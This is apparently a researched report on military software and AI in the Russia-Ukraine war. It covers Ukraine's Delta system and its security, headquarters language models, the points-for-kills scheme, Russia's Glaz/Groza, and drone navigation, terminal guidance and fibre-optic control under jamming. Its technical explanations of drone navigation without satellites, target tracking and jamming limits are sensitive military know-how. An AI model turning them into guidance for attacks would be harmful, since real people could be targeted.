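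The slower system has some advantages. A headquarters that sees every report may know about a friendly patrol in the wood, or may want to save its last guided shell for a better target. In Ukraine, senior commanders set priorities, boundaries and restrictions in advance and leave many individual decisions to the commander on the spot. They can follow events in Delta and intervene, but if the whole process takes three minutes, someone has to be watching as it happens.

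Speed also pressures crews to attack before anyone has checked the report. The target may be about to disappear, and an object that dozens of people can see on the map may seem well confirmed even if it was glimpsed only once. Commanders can require a second look before an attack on anything labelled "unknown" and check that the second report isn't a copy of the first. Andreasen recommends that exercises measure the time to a *correct* decision. Measuring only the time to a strike would teach crews to skip the check.

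### When the connection fails

Delta's servers are abroad, where Russian missiles can't hit them. But a unit needs an internet connection to reach them, and at the front it usually gets one through Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

Starlink has been reliable enough to make Delta practical, but it is a commercial service that an army can lose access to. In February 2026, Ukraine restricted Russian use of Starlink on long-range drones (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026).

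The usual remedy is to keep a local copy of the map on each device and synchronise it when the connection returns. Andreasen says armies should practise this. However, two crews may change the same record while offline. For example, one may mark a howitzer as destroyed while the other reports that it has moved. If the software keeps only the last report to arrive, it may discard the correct one, so it is safer to keep both with their times and ask a person to resolve the conflict.

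Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas Ukraine, told CEPA that both Delta and Kropyva can work offline. For Delta, this presumably means that users can still open what they have downloaded. They won't see a target that a neighbouring unit has just found.

Kropyva runs on an ordinary Android tablet and was built for soldiers with poor network connections. Volunteers from the charity Army SOS began developing software in 2015, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software* reports nearly 200,000 installations. An artillery crew marks its own position and the target on an offline map, and the program calculates how to aim the gun, allowing for wind and other conditions. Armies have done these ballistic calculations by machine for decades. Artem Palyutin of Army SOS says his team is adding AI to identify Russian tanks.

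Aniskina's study found that Kropyva had hundreds of thousands of users in 2025, while Delta had tens of thousands. Soldiers can load data from Delta or Vezha into Kropyva, which passes it on quickly within a battalion but not to neighbouring battalions. That is enough for a gun crew, but not for a general who needs to see the whole front. The study also describes a "software zoo" in which soldiers carry several devices because their programs don't work together. Common data standards would fix much of this, and making Delta the single channel for data exchange should push other developers towards adopting them.

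Software from Palantir, an American company whose tools combine and analyse large amounts of data, seems to supplement Delta at headquarters. Shipovich says Palantir's tools are excellent for visualising data but that Delta is better at collecting it, and that Ukrainians mostly use Palantir's software in command centres with strong internet connections. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls the company's work with the Ukrainian forces "a mutually beneficial partnership". None of these accounts describes Palantir's software as replacing Delta at the front. Much less is publicly known about which military decisions depend on it.

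### Stolen phones and accounts

A map that reaches every platoon has to be on thousands of devices, which the enemy may capture. Many soldiers use their own phones or donated ones. Palyutin admits that Russians have sometimes taken information from Kropyva, and says that his side hacks Russian systems too. Kropyva users log in with a name and password and see only what their job requires. The program can also erase itself if the enemy gets hold of it.

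Delta users can log in with a physical security key, which holds a secret number that never leaves the device. When a soldier logs in, the server sends a random challenge, and the key uses the secret number to sign both the challenge and the website's address. A fake login page can steal a password, but the real server would reject a signature made there because the fake page has a different address.

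The key doesn't protect a phone that is captured while logged in, so the ministry offers software that keeps military apps in an encrypted part of the phone, which an administrator can erase remotely. The software was still voluntary when CSIS described it in 2024. Limited permissions also reduce the damage, since a stolen platoon account shouldn't open a brigade's plans.

An intruder with a stolen account could do more harm by adding false data than by only reading the map. They could mark a Ukrainian position as Russian or fill an area with imaginary targets. Each record carries the name of the user who made it, so administrators can block the account and review everything it added, but only after someone notices the problem. A report from only one account is therefore a weak basis for a strike near friendly troops.

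Allied specialists regularly try to break into Delta to find its flaws, according to Aniskina's study. The ministry says an independent assessment found that the system still met all cybersecurity standards after it added Vezha and Avengers. That result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out undiscovered flaws.

Ukraine now plans to share Delta's source code with its allies. Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer at the centre that develops Delta, said Ukrainian companies would get access by the end of 2026 and foreign partners would follow in 2027 after security tests (Allison, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, 2026). Three days later, Germany signed a letter of intent to use and help develop the system. Germany will not receive Ukrainian combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive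 access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). Sharing the code may help programmers find more flaws, but it will also give Russian spies more places to look for it.

### Language models in headquarters

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which allows it to answer questions and draft documents. Ukraine's headquarters use these models for very different tasks.

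The simplest use is technical support. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gave all Delta users an assistant that answers questions such as how to plot a route. The ministry's *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* says that the assistant handles about a quarter of the queries users submit through the website, and that people now wait one-thirtieth as long for a reply. It draws only on approved instructions for the software, so a bad answer usually only wastes time.

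A more ambitious system, SPECTR, connects a chatbot to Delta and other military software so that commanders can ask it questions about the battlefield. A1, an AI centre that the ministry set up in March 2026 with British support, developed it. *Будет прогнозировать действия противника*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says several combat units were testing it by late September. The centre's head, Danylo Tsvok, said SPECTR would help officers choose between plans and predict what the enemy might do.

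Finding information is the easier part. If an officer asks which howitzers have fired from a certain wood this week, the software can search Delta's records and the model can summarise the results. The summary may lose an important detail, such as by changing "possible howitzer" to "howitzer". Linking every statement to the original record would let the officer check it, if there is time.

Predictions are harder to check. A model can write a convincing account of where Russia will attack next whether or not the data support it. To test its forecasts, A1 would have to record them in advance and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that tomorrow's attacks will come where today's did. It has not published such results. Secrecy may be the reason, though the system is also very new.

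NATO Allied Command Transformation is helping to add a model to Delta that looks for patterns in the density and direction of activity rather than in language. The command says the model doesn't track individuals. Tsvok said in Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that AI was already changing warfare, and by then Ukraine was using it to help plan operations. But in April he had told the Associated Press that full integration across the battlefield could still be several years away.

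### Points for confirmed strikes

Delta also tracks points for a programme called Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints. A unit uploads video of a strike, and once officials verify it, the unit receives points to spend on drones, jammers and ground robots in an online government shop. Mills, in *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine*, reports that a unit earns 12 points for killing a soldier, 20 for damaging a tank and as many as 50 for destroying a mobile rocket system.

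Drone units now get much of their equipment through the programme. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* reported in 2026 that units had ordered goods worth about 14 billion hryvnia (roughly $310 million) through it that year. Fedorov said that about 95% of drone units were using it and that its deliveries came on top of ordinary supplies.

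The ministry uses points to steer crews whose individual attacks it doesn't control. In September 2025, when Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry, the ministry doubled the reward for killing or wounding soldiers. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that capturing a soldier now earns ten times as many points as killing one. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* describes another change, which gave crews twice as many points for hitting a drone operator as for hitting an ordinary infantryman. In 2026 the ministry extended the scheme to snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation.

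The incentive can also lead a crew to attack a different target from the one its commander needs hit. Suppose a crew has a 50% chance of killing a soldier and a 20% chance of damaging a tank. By Mills's values, attacking the soldier earns 6 points on average and attacking the tank earns 4, even if the tank is about to attack a Ukrainian trench. A commander can order the crew to attack the tank. The ministry can also change the values, but its changes will always lag behind the fighting.

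Verification makes it harder to invent hits or claim someone else's. It also produces a large archive of labelled strikes that developers can use to train AI. Officials review the video only after the attack, so they can refuse points for a wrong target but can't prevent the strike. A crew that is short of drones may be tempted to treat a doubtful sighting as a soldier, because a hit would help replace its equipment. To prevent this, someone has to check the target before launch, preferably someone who doesn't share the points.

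Ukrainian officials cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) call the programme the only one of its kind in the world. The newspaper described a video submitted by a unit in which the drone zooms in on the face of a soldier who appears to be dead. Confirming a kill may require such a picture.

### Russia's separate tools

Russia spent about two decades trying to build one automated system to connect its commanders, sensors and weapons. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, CSIS, 2026) explains why it has turned to smaller programs. The report draws on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels, so many of the claims about how well these programs work come from the people who make or use them.

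Russia's defence ministry began by standardising terms and data formats, and in 2013 it adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, for its command software. A tactical system based on this approach was in production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links and poor resistance to jamming. Bondar blames the way the work was organised more than the technology. The state institutes were good at building missiles but slow at writing software, and they were still collecting users' requirements on paper questionnaires.

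Russian soldiers found their own tools. They marked targets in AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and shared drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russia banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted the units that relied on it, but many kept using it because they had nothing as good. In early 2025 an altered copy of AlpineQuest circulated with spyware that sent out users' locations, contacts and files.

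The most important replacement is a set of programs called Glaz/Groza. A drone operator using Glaz puts the crosshairs on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet or laptop running Groza, which calculates the settings for aiming the guns. An officer passes these to the gun crew. When the first shell lands, the drone operator marks the point of impact, and Groza calculates a correction.

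Bondar says that this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. The improvement is plausible, but she gives no measurements from a sample of attacks. Most of the process is geometry and ballistics, as it is in Kropyva. A newer version also lets units reserve radio frequencies and plan drone routes, to deal with the same friendly jamming that Mission Control is meant to prevent.

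Russia has also announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. Field trials were due to start in autumn 2025. Ukrainian military sources told CSIS about another program, Astra-M, which resembles Delta, but it isn't clear whether Russia will deploy it widely. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in managing drones. That estimate is now old, though Bondar told the New York Times in August 2026 that Ukraine still had an edge.

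AI has a limited role in these systems too. The Russian military rates its software for analysing images and sound as usable in the field or close to it, but its language software as still in early research. It has a strong reason to improve the language software, since one Russian analysis found that commanders spend more than 55% of their planning time on documents. Bondar expects developers to adapt models that anyone can download, such as China's Qwen and Meta's LLaMA, and run them on closed military networks.

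In mid-2025 Russia began building a central database of drone strikes. It links each video to the pilot's personal number, which makes results harder to fake and lets instructors see who is improving. The videos also become training data for AI. Much of this resembles what Ukraine does with Delta. The details come partly from an official video that Bondar thinks was most likely propaganda.

The main architectural difference between Ukraine's Delta and Russia's Glaz/Groza is how many people can use a sighting. In Delta, any unit with permission can open the record and attack the target. Glaz/Groza mainly connects a drone team to particular guns, so a better-placed crew in the next brigade may never hear of the target. One advantage of the Russian arrangement is that an intruder who gets into one small network won't necessarily see the rest of the front.

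Both armies got their best early tools from volunteers, though Ukraine's army was slow to accept them. Russia now spreads successful programs mainly through training. For example, one volunteer-run drone school teaches Glaz/Groza as part of a ten-day course. Ukraine has relied more on frequent updates and on soldiers seeing the benefit for themselves, with mobile teams to train them. According to Bondar, Russia often lags in inventing new tools but quickly expands the use of those that work.

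It is harder to compare how far each side delegates the decision to fire. Andreasen says that Ukraine often leaves it to the lowest-ranking commander able to act, but he saw only some units. In Glaz/Groza, the officer directing the guns can send them a complete mission, so the software doesn't require approval from a distant headquarters. A Russian commander might still insist on approval, and an order that the software can send in seconds could then wait half an hour.

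## How does a drone navigate and hit its target when its signals are jammed?

Jamming creates two separate problems for an attack drone. When satellite signals are blocked, the drone's computer can no longer determine its position, and when the radio link is blocked, the pilot can no longer steer. Solving one problem does little for the other. A drone that reaches the right village without satellites may still miss the truck parked there, and terminal guidance, which steers the drone in the last part of its flight, is useless until the truck is in view.

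Short-range FPV drones usually have only the second problem, because they don't have satellite navigation. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. The team's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation system, so pilots relied on their knowledge of the terrain and on spoken directions from a navigator, who could usually watch the video. These methods aren't enough for a drone that flies 100 km behind the front.

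### Finding the way without satellites

Inertial navigation is the oldest method. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. Starting from a known point, a computer adds up the accelerations to get the drone's speed, then adds up the speeds to get its position. No jammer can interfere with this, because it needs no outside signal, but the errors add up as well. If an accelerometer constantly reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of gravity, the error in position is:

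error = ½ × 0.01 × (time in seconds)²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone's estimated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. A gyroscope error can be worse, because if it makes the computer's estimate of the drone's tilt wrong by a tenth of a degree, the computer mistakes part of gravity for a sideways acceleration of 0.017 metres per second squared. Better sensors drift much more slowly, but they are expensive for a drone that flies only once.

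A camera can reduce the drift. In visual odometry, software picks out distinctive points on the ground, finds them again in the next image and calculates how far the drone has moved. From 100 metres up, a camera with a 40-degree field of view covers a width of about 73 metres of ground. In an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 11 cm, so a shift of 10 pixels means the drone has moved about 1.1 metres. From 1,000 metres up, the same movement would shift the image by only one pixel.

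The software also needs the drone's height, since a 10% error in height causes a 10% error in distance. A one-degree tilt shifts the image by 16 pixels, more than the drone's movement did. Engineers therefore combine the camera with gyroscopes, which measure the tilt so that the software can subtract the shift it causes.

Skydio, an American company, has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. In the 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar reports that the company's camera-based navigation at first worked only below 30 metres, because the camera picked up too few usable features from higher up. Skydio later extended the limit to 300 metres.

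Even good visual odometry drifts. An error of 1% of the distance flown puts a drone 1 km off after 100 km. Software can correct this by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite pictures. A good match gives the drone's actual position, which removes the accumulated error and can also expose spoofing.

Matching usually takes two steps. The method in *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) first finds the satellite image that looks most like the camera's view, then lines up details in the two images to calculate the position more precisely. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar process for drones that strike up to 200 km behind the front. Their onboard software compares roads, rivers and the outlines of objects with satellite images in its memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense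 Ministry* (2026).

Fields are hard to navigate by because they look much alike, and a single view may match dozens of places on the map. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) proposes keeping all the plausible positions until later views rule some of them out. How long this takes depends on how distinctive the terrain is and how outdated the map is. In the paper's tests, sending the drone on a detour to look for better landmarks did not help, because all the terrain within reach was about equally distinctive.

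Newer matching software works fairly well despite changes in season, light and weather, but it fails where landmarks no longer exist, a serious limitation in Ukraine, where shelling has destroyed whole towns. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) describes an alternative that compares the shapes of buildings with a map of their outlines. Roof colour and season should matter less with this method, but it needs standing buildings, so it doesn't work over open farmland.

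### Snow, water, cloud and darkness

Fresh snow hides field boundaries and small roads, and leaves large areas with few features to track. *One year in a forest* (2026) tested several navigation systems on the same subarctic routes in different seasons. ORB-SLAM3, a widely used visual system, completed only one control run without losing its place on the map. It also failed when several images in a row had too few features, such as while climbing a snowbank. The researchers concluded that matching across seasons remains a significant challenge. The tests took place at ground level, so the results don't transfer directly to a drone.

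Over open water, the only visible features are waves, which cause errors in visual odometry because they move, and which don't appear on any map. A shoreline or an island can let the drone fix its position again. Cloud below the drone hides the ground. The drone can fly under the cloud, but that puts it within range of more guns.

In the dark, an ordinary camera picks up little except lights. A thermal camera still works, but its images are hard to compare with daytime satellite photographs, because a road that looks pale in sunlight may look bright or dark in infrared, depending on how much heat it has kept.

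Rain can blur a drone's camera even in daylight. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a test in western Ukraine in which a large reconnaissance drone photographed a car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the car. In an area with air defences, it might not have survived the extra 20 minutes.

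A long-range drone therefore combines several methods. A tracking filter, like those air defences use to follow Shaheds, can estimate the drone's position from inertial sensors and visual odometry, then correct the estimate whenever there is a clear match with the map.

These methods are most useful on flights deep into Russia. Bondar describes a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border and routes with more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. An industry representative told her that some Ukrainian drones compare camera images with stored satellite and terrain data on the way. The Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of the route by itself, but a person controlled most of the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not say how the operators stayed in contact with it.

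### How terminal guidance keeps hold of a target

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company founded by Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes one of the best-documented terminal guidance systems. Its TFL-1 module, a camera with a small computer, replaces an FPV drone's front camera. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Joanna Kakissis describes a demonstration outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road and selected the car on the screen. A red flash showed that the software had locked on. The pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself.

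The software takes over for about the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in 18 seconds. The company has since announced a longer range. According to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, pilots of the Kolibri 10 Advance, a new drone with the TFL-1, can select targets up to 1,000 metres away, including vehicles moving at 80 km/h.

According to Bondar, one program follows the target in the video, and another turns the target's position in the picture into flight commands. A neural network also keeps redrawing the target's outline.

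A simple tracker stores the small patch of the image that the pilot marked. In each new frame, it searches nearby for the area that looks most like the patch. But the target's appearance keeps changing. In the 640-pixel view used above, a car 4 metres long covers about 7 pixels from 500 metres away and about 70 from 50 metres. It may also turn or drive into shadow. The car therefore soon stops resembling the original patch. The software can replace the patch in every frame, but then small errors accumulate. A patch that includes a little of the hedge behind the car may include more in each new frame, until the software is tracking the hedge instead of the car.

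Object recognition helps a drone keep track of its target. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one of his software's biggest improvements was the ability to recognise a vehicle as it passes through shadows or treelines, where a tracker that only compares pixels may lose it. A network trained on vehicles can distinguish the edges of the whole car from a hedge. According to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises a Le Monde report, the TFL-1 has a separate neural-network mode for armoured targets.

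If the target disappears behind a tree, the software can use the target's last speed and direction to predict where it will reappear. If a car driving at 40 km/h is hidden for two seconds, the software searches around a point about 22 metres further along the car's path and compares what it finds with the stored appearance of the target. The search area grows the longer the car is hidden, because it may have braked or turned off. Andreasen, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, still lists finding a target again after a short interruption among the features armies need in the near term, so many current systems probably do it badly or not at all.

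This is also a likely moment for the software to switch to the wrong object. If two similar trucks enter a wood and only one comes out, the software may follow that one even if it is the wrong truck. It can also switch when a person runs past the target or another vehicle overtakes it.

Software that corrects the pilot's aim carries a related risk. "Mex", a Ukrainian pilot, told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters in November 2025 that his guidance system had been trained on cars and motorcycles and would adjust to the car if his mark was slightly off. This helps when there is only one car, but if a second vehicle is close by, the system may move the mark to the wrong one.

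Pilots can correct some mistakes while they still have a connection. VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, lets them make small adjustments during the final approach. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone continues towards whatever the software is following.

### What it can and can't do against jamming

Terminal guidance works best against the small jammers that protect individual vehicles and positions. Bondar puts their radius at about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can lock on to the target from 500 metres away, before the drone enters the jammed area.

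Larger jammers can cut the link several kilometres from the target, long before the drone can lock on. VGI-9 partly solves this with a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The drone isn't navigating in this mode, so a sideways drift of 3 metres a second would put it 360 metres off course after two minutes. If the jamming extends all the way to the target, the pilot can't select the target at all.

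The system also needs a target that stands out from the background, which is particularly hard to find in summer, according to "Michael", who commands the Typhoon drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard. In a 2025 interview with Forbes, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), he called his unit's tests "quite inconclusive". He thought the feature would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Cheap cameras make targets harder to distinguish, since many FPV drones send low-resolution analogue video.

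### How often do guided drones hit?

The most widely quoted figures come from Bondar. She reports that autonomous navigation, which in her study includes terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She says this makes success three to four times more likely, and that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine.

The arithmetic is simple. If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is:

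drones per hit = 1 ÷ hit rate

At 15% this gives 6.7 drones, and at 70% it gives 1.4. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of at least one hit needs more:

| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 43% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

The last column assumes that each attack is independent. If a jammer brings down the first drone, the second is likely to fail for the same reason, so the real number can be higher.

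Bondar's figures are not quite consistent. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 70–80% multiplies it by 3.5 to 4, but starting from 10% multiplies it by seven or eight. "Three to four times" therefore applies only to the top of her starting range, while "eight or nine" drones corresponds to a hit rate of about 12%, near the bottom.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Elsewhere in the study, she says that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a 10–15% success rate, but that highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. A rate of 70–80% is about 1.4 to 2.7 times what those operators achieve.

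None of this comes from a controlled trial. Bondar says several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. They were well placed to know, but some of them were selling the technology, and they may have been repeating a number already in circulation. In July 2024, 80% was a prediction by a Ukrainian official, who told Reuters that AI-operated FPV drones could reach around that level, according to a report carried by the Christian Science Monitor.

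The sample was also small. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* reports that only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024 definitely had AI guidance, though Bondar thought the true number could be much higher.

The Fourth Law's claims have a similar basis. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that the hit rate rose from 20% to 80% in preliminary results from one brigade. According to a company release reported by Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media, the module made missions two to five times as successful and added 10–20% to the cost of a drone.

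Early results from other users were less consistent. Velhan reports that all of the first ten test launches hit their targets. The 412th Nemesis brigade then used the system in combat, and a pilot said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Both samples are tiny. A system with a true hit rate of 80% would hit all ten targets in about one of every nine such tests, and ten hits out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 70%. The combat result is more relevant, and it is well below 80%.

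Other manufacturers' numbers are also hard to check. The president of the American company Shield AI claims that munitions using its software have hit rates of 75% or higher in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. DW describes press reports that many of the German company Helsing's HX-2 drones failed to take off or soon crashed during tests in Ukraine in 2025, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputed these reports and called the first results "encouraging".

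### How much could guidance have helped one unit?

Jajcay kept statistics for his own team, which flew ordinary radio-controlled drones. In 43% of the sorties it launched, the drone hit its intended target and the warhead exploded. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% if he included missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, technical faults or interference. Either figure could be quoted as the team's "hit rate".

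Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of the sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all of these drones, and they had then succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62% (43 ÷ 69). That is a large improvement, but less than one and a half times the original rate. Guidance may also prevent some piloting errors and carry a drone through the last metres when a hill blocks the signal. It can't fix a dead battery or a warhead that fails to explode, and such failures happened in about 10% of his team's sorties.

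Losses to jamming vary greatly between units and periods. Jajcay's figure was 31%, but Forbes reported that jamming stopped at least half of FPV drones, and DroneXL (2026), citing the New York Times in April, reported that roughly 90% of Ukrainian drones crash because of it. A unit that loses nine in ten drones to jamming could easily triple its hit rate with software that works, but Jajcay's team could not have done so because its hit rate was already 43%.

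The module can be worth buying even if the company's claims are greatly exaggerated. If it adds 10% to the cost of a drone, the cost per hit falls as soon as the hit rate rises by more than a tenth, for example from 43% to 48%.

### Why experienced pilots still fly by hand

Andreasen writes that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack manually because this gives them a higher probability of a kill than the available tracking software does. They can choose the exact point to hit, adjust to a moving or partly hidden target, and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. Michael, the National Guard commander, said that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could match the 80% claimed by developers.

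This doesn't contradict Bondar, because the two compare different pilots in different conditions. In an invented example, an experienced pilot hits 80% of the time with a clear link and 10% under jamming, a new pilot hits 30% and 5%, and the software hits 60% in either case. The experienced pilot does better by hand when the link is clear, but both pilots do much better with the software under jamming.

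If half of all attacks are jammed, the new pilot hits the target 17.5% of the time by hand and 60% with the software, which is 3.4 times the manual rate and close to Bondar's result. The experienced pilot hits 45% of the time by hand and 70% by using the software only when the link fails. An army with many new pilots would therefore gain a lot from the software, while its best pilots would leave it off in many attacks.

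Andreasen and Bondar also measure different outcomes. Andreasen writes about kills, while Bondar notes that current systems aim for a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest part. A strike on the thick front armour may count as a hit without stopping the tank.

The software may save the most time in training. Bondar says soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Jajcay says the basic Ukrainian course for FPV pilots took about five weeks and that becoming highly proficient could take months.

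The best pilots also benefit in some attacks. Mex told Reuters that he could not have hit what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 km away without the additional guidance. This was a single strike, but a long, weak radio link makes manual control difficult in attacks of this kind.

### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone keeps the pilot in control all the way to the target. It unwinds a spool of glass fibre, about as thin as a hair, behind it in flight, and light in the fibre carries the pilot's commands one way and video the other. Radio jammers don't affect the light, hills don't block it, and the drone sends out no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact and can abandon the attack in the last second, which isn't possible with terminal guidance once the link has failed.

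A fibre-optic drone's range depends on how much cable it can lift. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported in January that most units flew these drones to 15–25 km and some were learning to work at up to 50 km. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and Jajcay gives 1.5 kg as the maximum explosive charge for the most common FPV drones, so a long cable requires a larger drone or a smaller warhead.

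The cable also limits how the drone can fly. Jajcay, who had not used fibre-optic drones himself, heard from other operators that the drones couldn't easily circle or double back without tangling the cable, and that several operators resisted using them. But the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* found that tangling was less of a problem than expected, because a fast drone can lay its cable even in a forest without snagging it. Bad spools cause losses too. Ukrainian manufacturers told Ukrainska Pravda that a kink or uneven winding could ruin a spool, and that most of the country's winding machines were homemade.

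In 2025 Jajcay put the cost of a fibre-optic drone with 10 km of cable at about twice that of a comparable radio-controlled one. Early in 2026, Chinese suppliers raised the price of fibre from about $4–5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. At $20 per kilometre, 35 km of fibre costs $700, compared with about $420 for a Starlink terminal (18,000 hryvnia at the article's exchange rate) and $50 to $100 for a TFL-1 module.

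In 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier reported an even steeper price rise, from $300 to $2,500 for a 50 km spool, and said the army was using fibre less than before. Part of the demand comes from AI data centres.

Despite the price, Ukraine greatly increased its purchases. In January 2026, a specialist at one of its military centres estimated that at most 15% of drones along the whole front used fibre. By late April, the defence ministry had delivered 92% as many fibre-optic drones as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, put the fibre-optic share of the National Guard's drones at 70% in September, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its figure may not be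 typical.

Roy Gardiner, an analyst who spoke to 404 Media, expects the shortage of fibre to speed up the move to partial autonomy. The National Guard's purchases suggest that, for now, many units would rather pay for a cable that keeps a pilot in control.

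## How much has AI changed results on the battlefield?

Better hit rates for individual drones don't necessarily change the course of a war, because the enemy can reroute trucks, repair bridges or build more jammers. In a June 2025 report, the Institute for the Study of War called promises of an immediate AI drone revolution premature. Kateryna Stepanenko, who wrote it, gave several reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

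One problem was that machine vision didn't work well enough. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for almost two years called it "raw". It had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Russia had similar problems. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 attack drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment into a pile of debris. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and easier to mass-produce. Ukraine was also short of money, computing power and specialists, while the Kremlin was tightening control over the volunteer groups behind much of Russia's drone innovation.

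Stepanenko also did not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if a person still had to pick its target. Most of Ukraine's "AI drones" today would not meet that definition.

Her point about scale no longer holds under a lower standard. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that over 200 companies make AI-enabled drones. These figures count products and companies, so they don't show what share of strikes involves AI. The ministry wants to put AI on every front-line drone, which implies that many still lack it.

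Cost is less of an obstacle too. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reports that the cheapest version of the TFL-1 guidance module costs $150, which is more than the $50 to $100 given in other reports but still cheap. Russian centralisation also seems to matter less. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* cites an April 2026 CSIS report that describes Russia as combining decentralised innovation with state coordination.

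The other reasons have remained more relevant. Experienced pilots still often fly the final attack by hand, and Ukraine's National Guard now buys mostly fibre-optic drones.

The manufacturer who called machine vision "raw" also said that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In 2026, the strongest evidence of AI's effect on the war came from drones of this kind.

### The campaign against Crimea's supply routes

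Russia supplies Crimea and its southern front partly by the R-280, a 700-kilometre coastal road from Rostov-on-Don. The road became more important after Ukraine damaged the Crimean Bridge in 2022 and Russia restricted fuel and other hazardous cargo on the bridge.

ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts event by event, counted 361 Ukrainian attacks along this corridor in the first half of 2026 (*Ukraine's drone campaign is dismantling Russia's military supply network*, 2026). In January and February, Ukraine carried out 20 to 25 attacks a month, mainly on radars, air defences and depots. The monthly count rose to 46 in March and 80 in April, as Ukraine increasingly attacked trucks and fuel tankers. In June it also began attacking bridges and railways.

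On 11 June RBC-Ukraine reported the defence ministry's claim that Ukraine had quadrupled its destruction of equipment and supply routes at operational depth (roughly 20 to 200 km behind the front) "over the past few months". The ministry gave AI much of the credit. It said AI is used for navigation and terminal guidance, for planning routes around Russian radars, and for telling real equipment from decoys by shape, texture and engine heat. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) covered the same statement.

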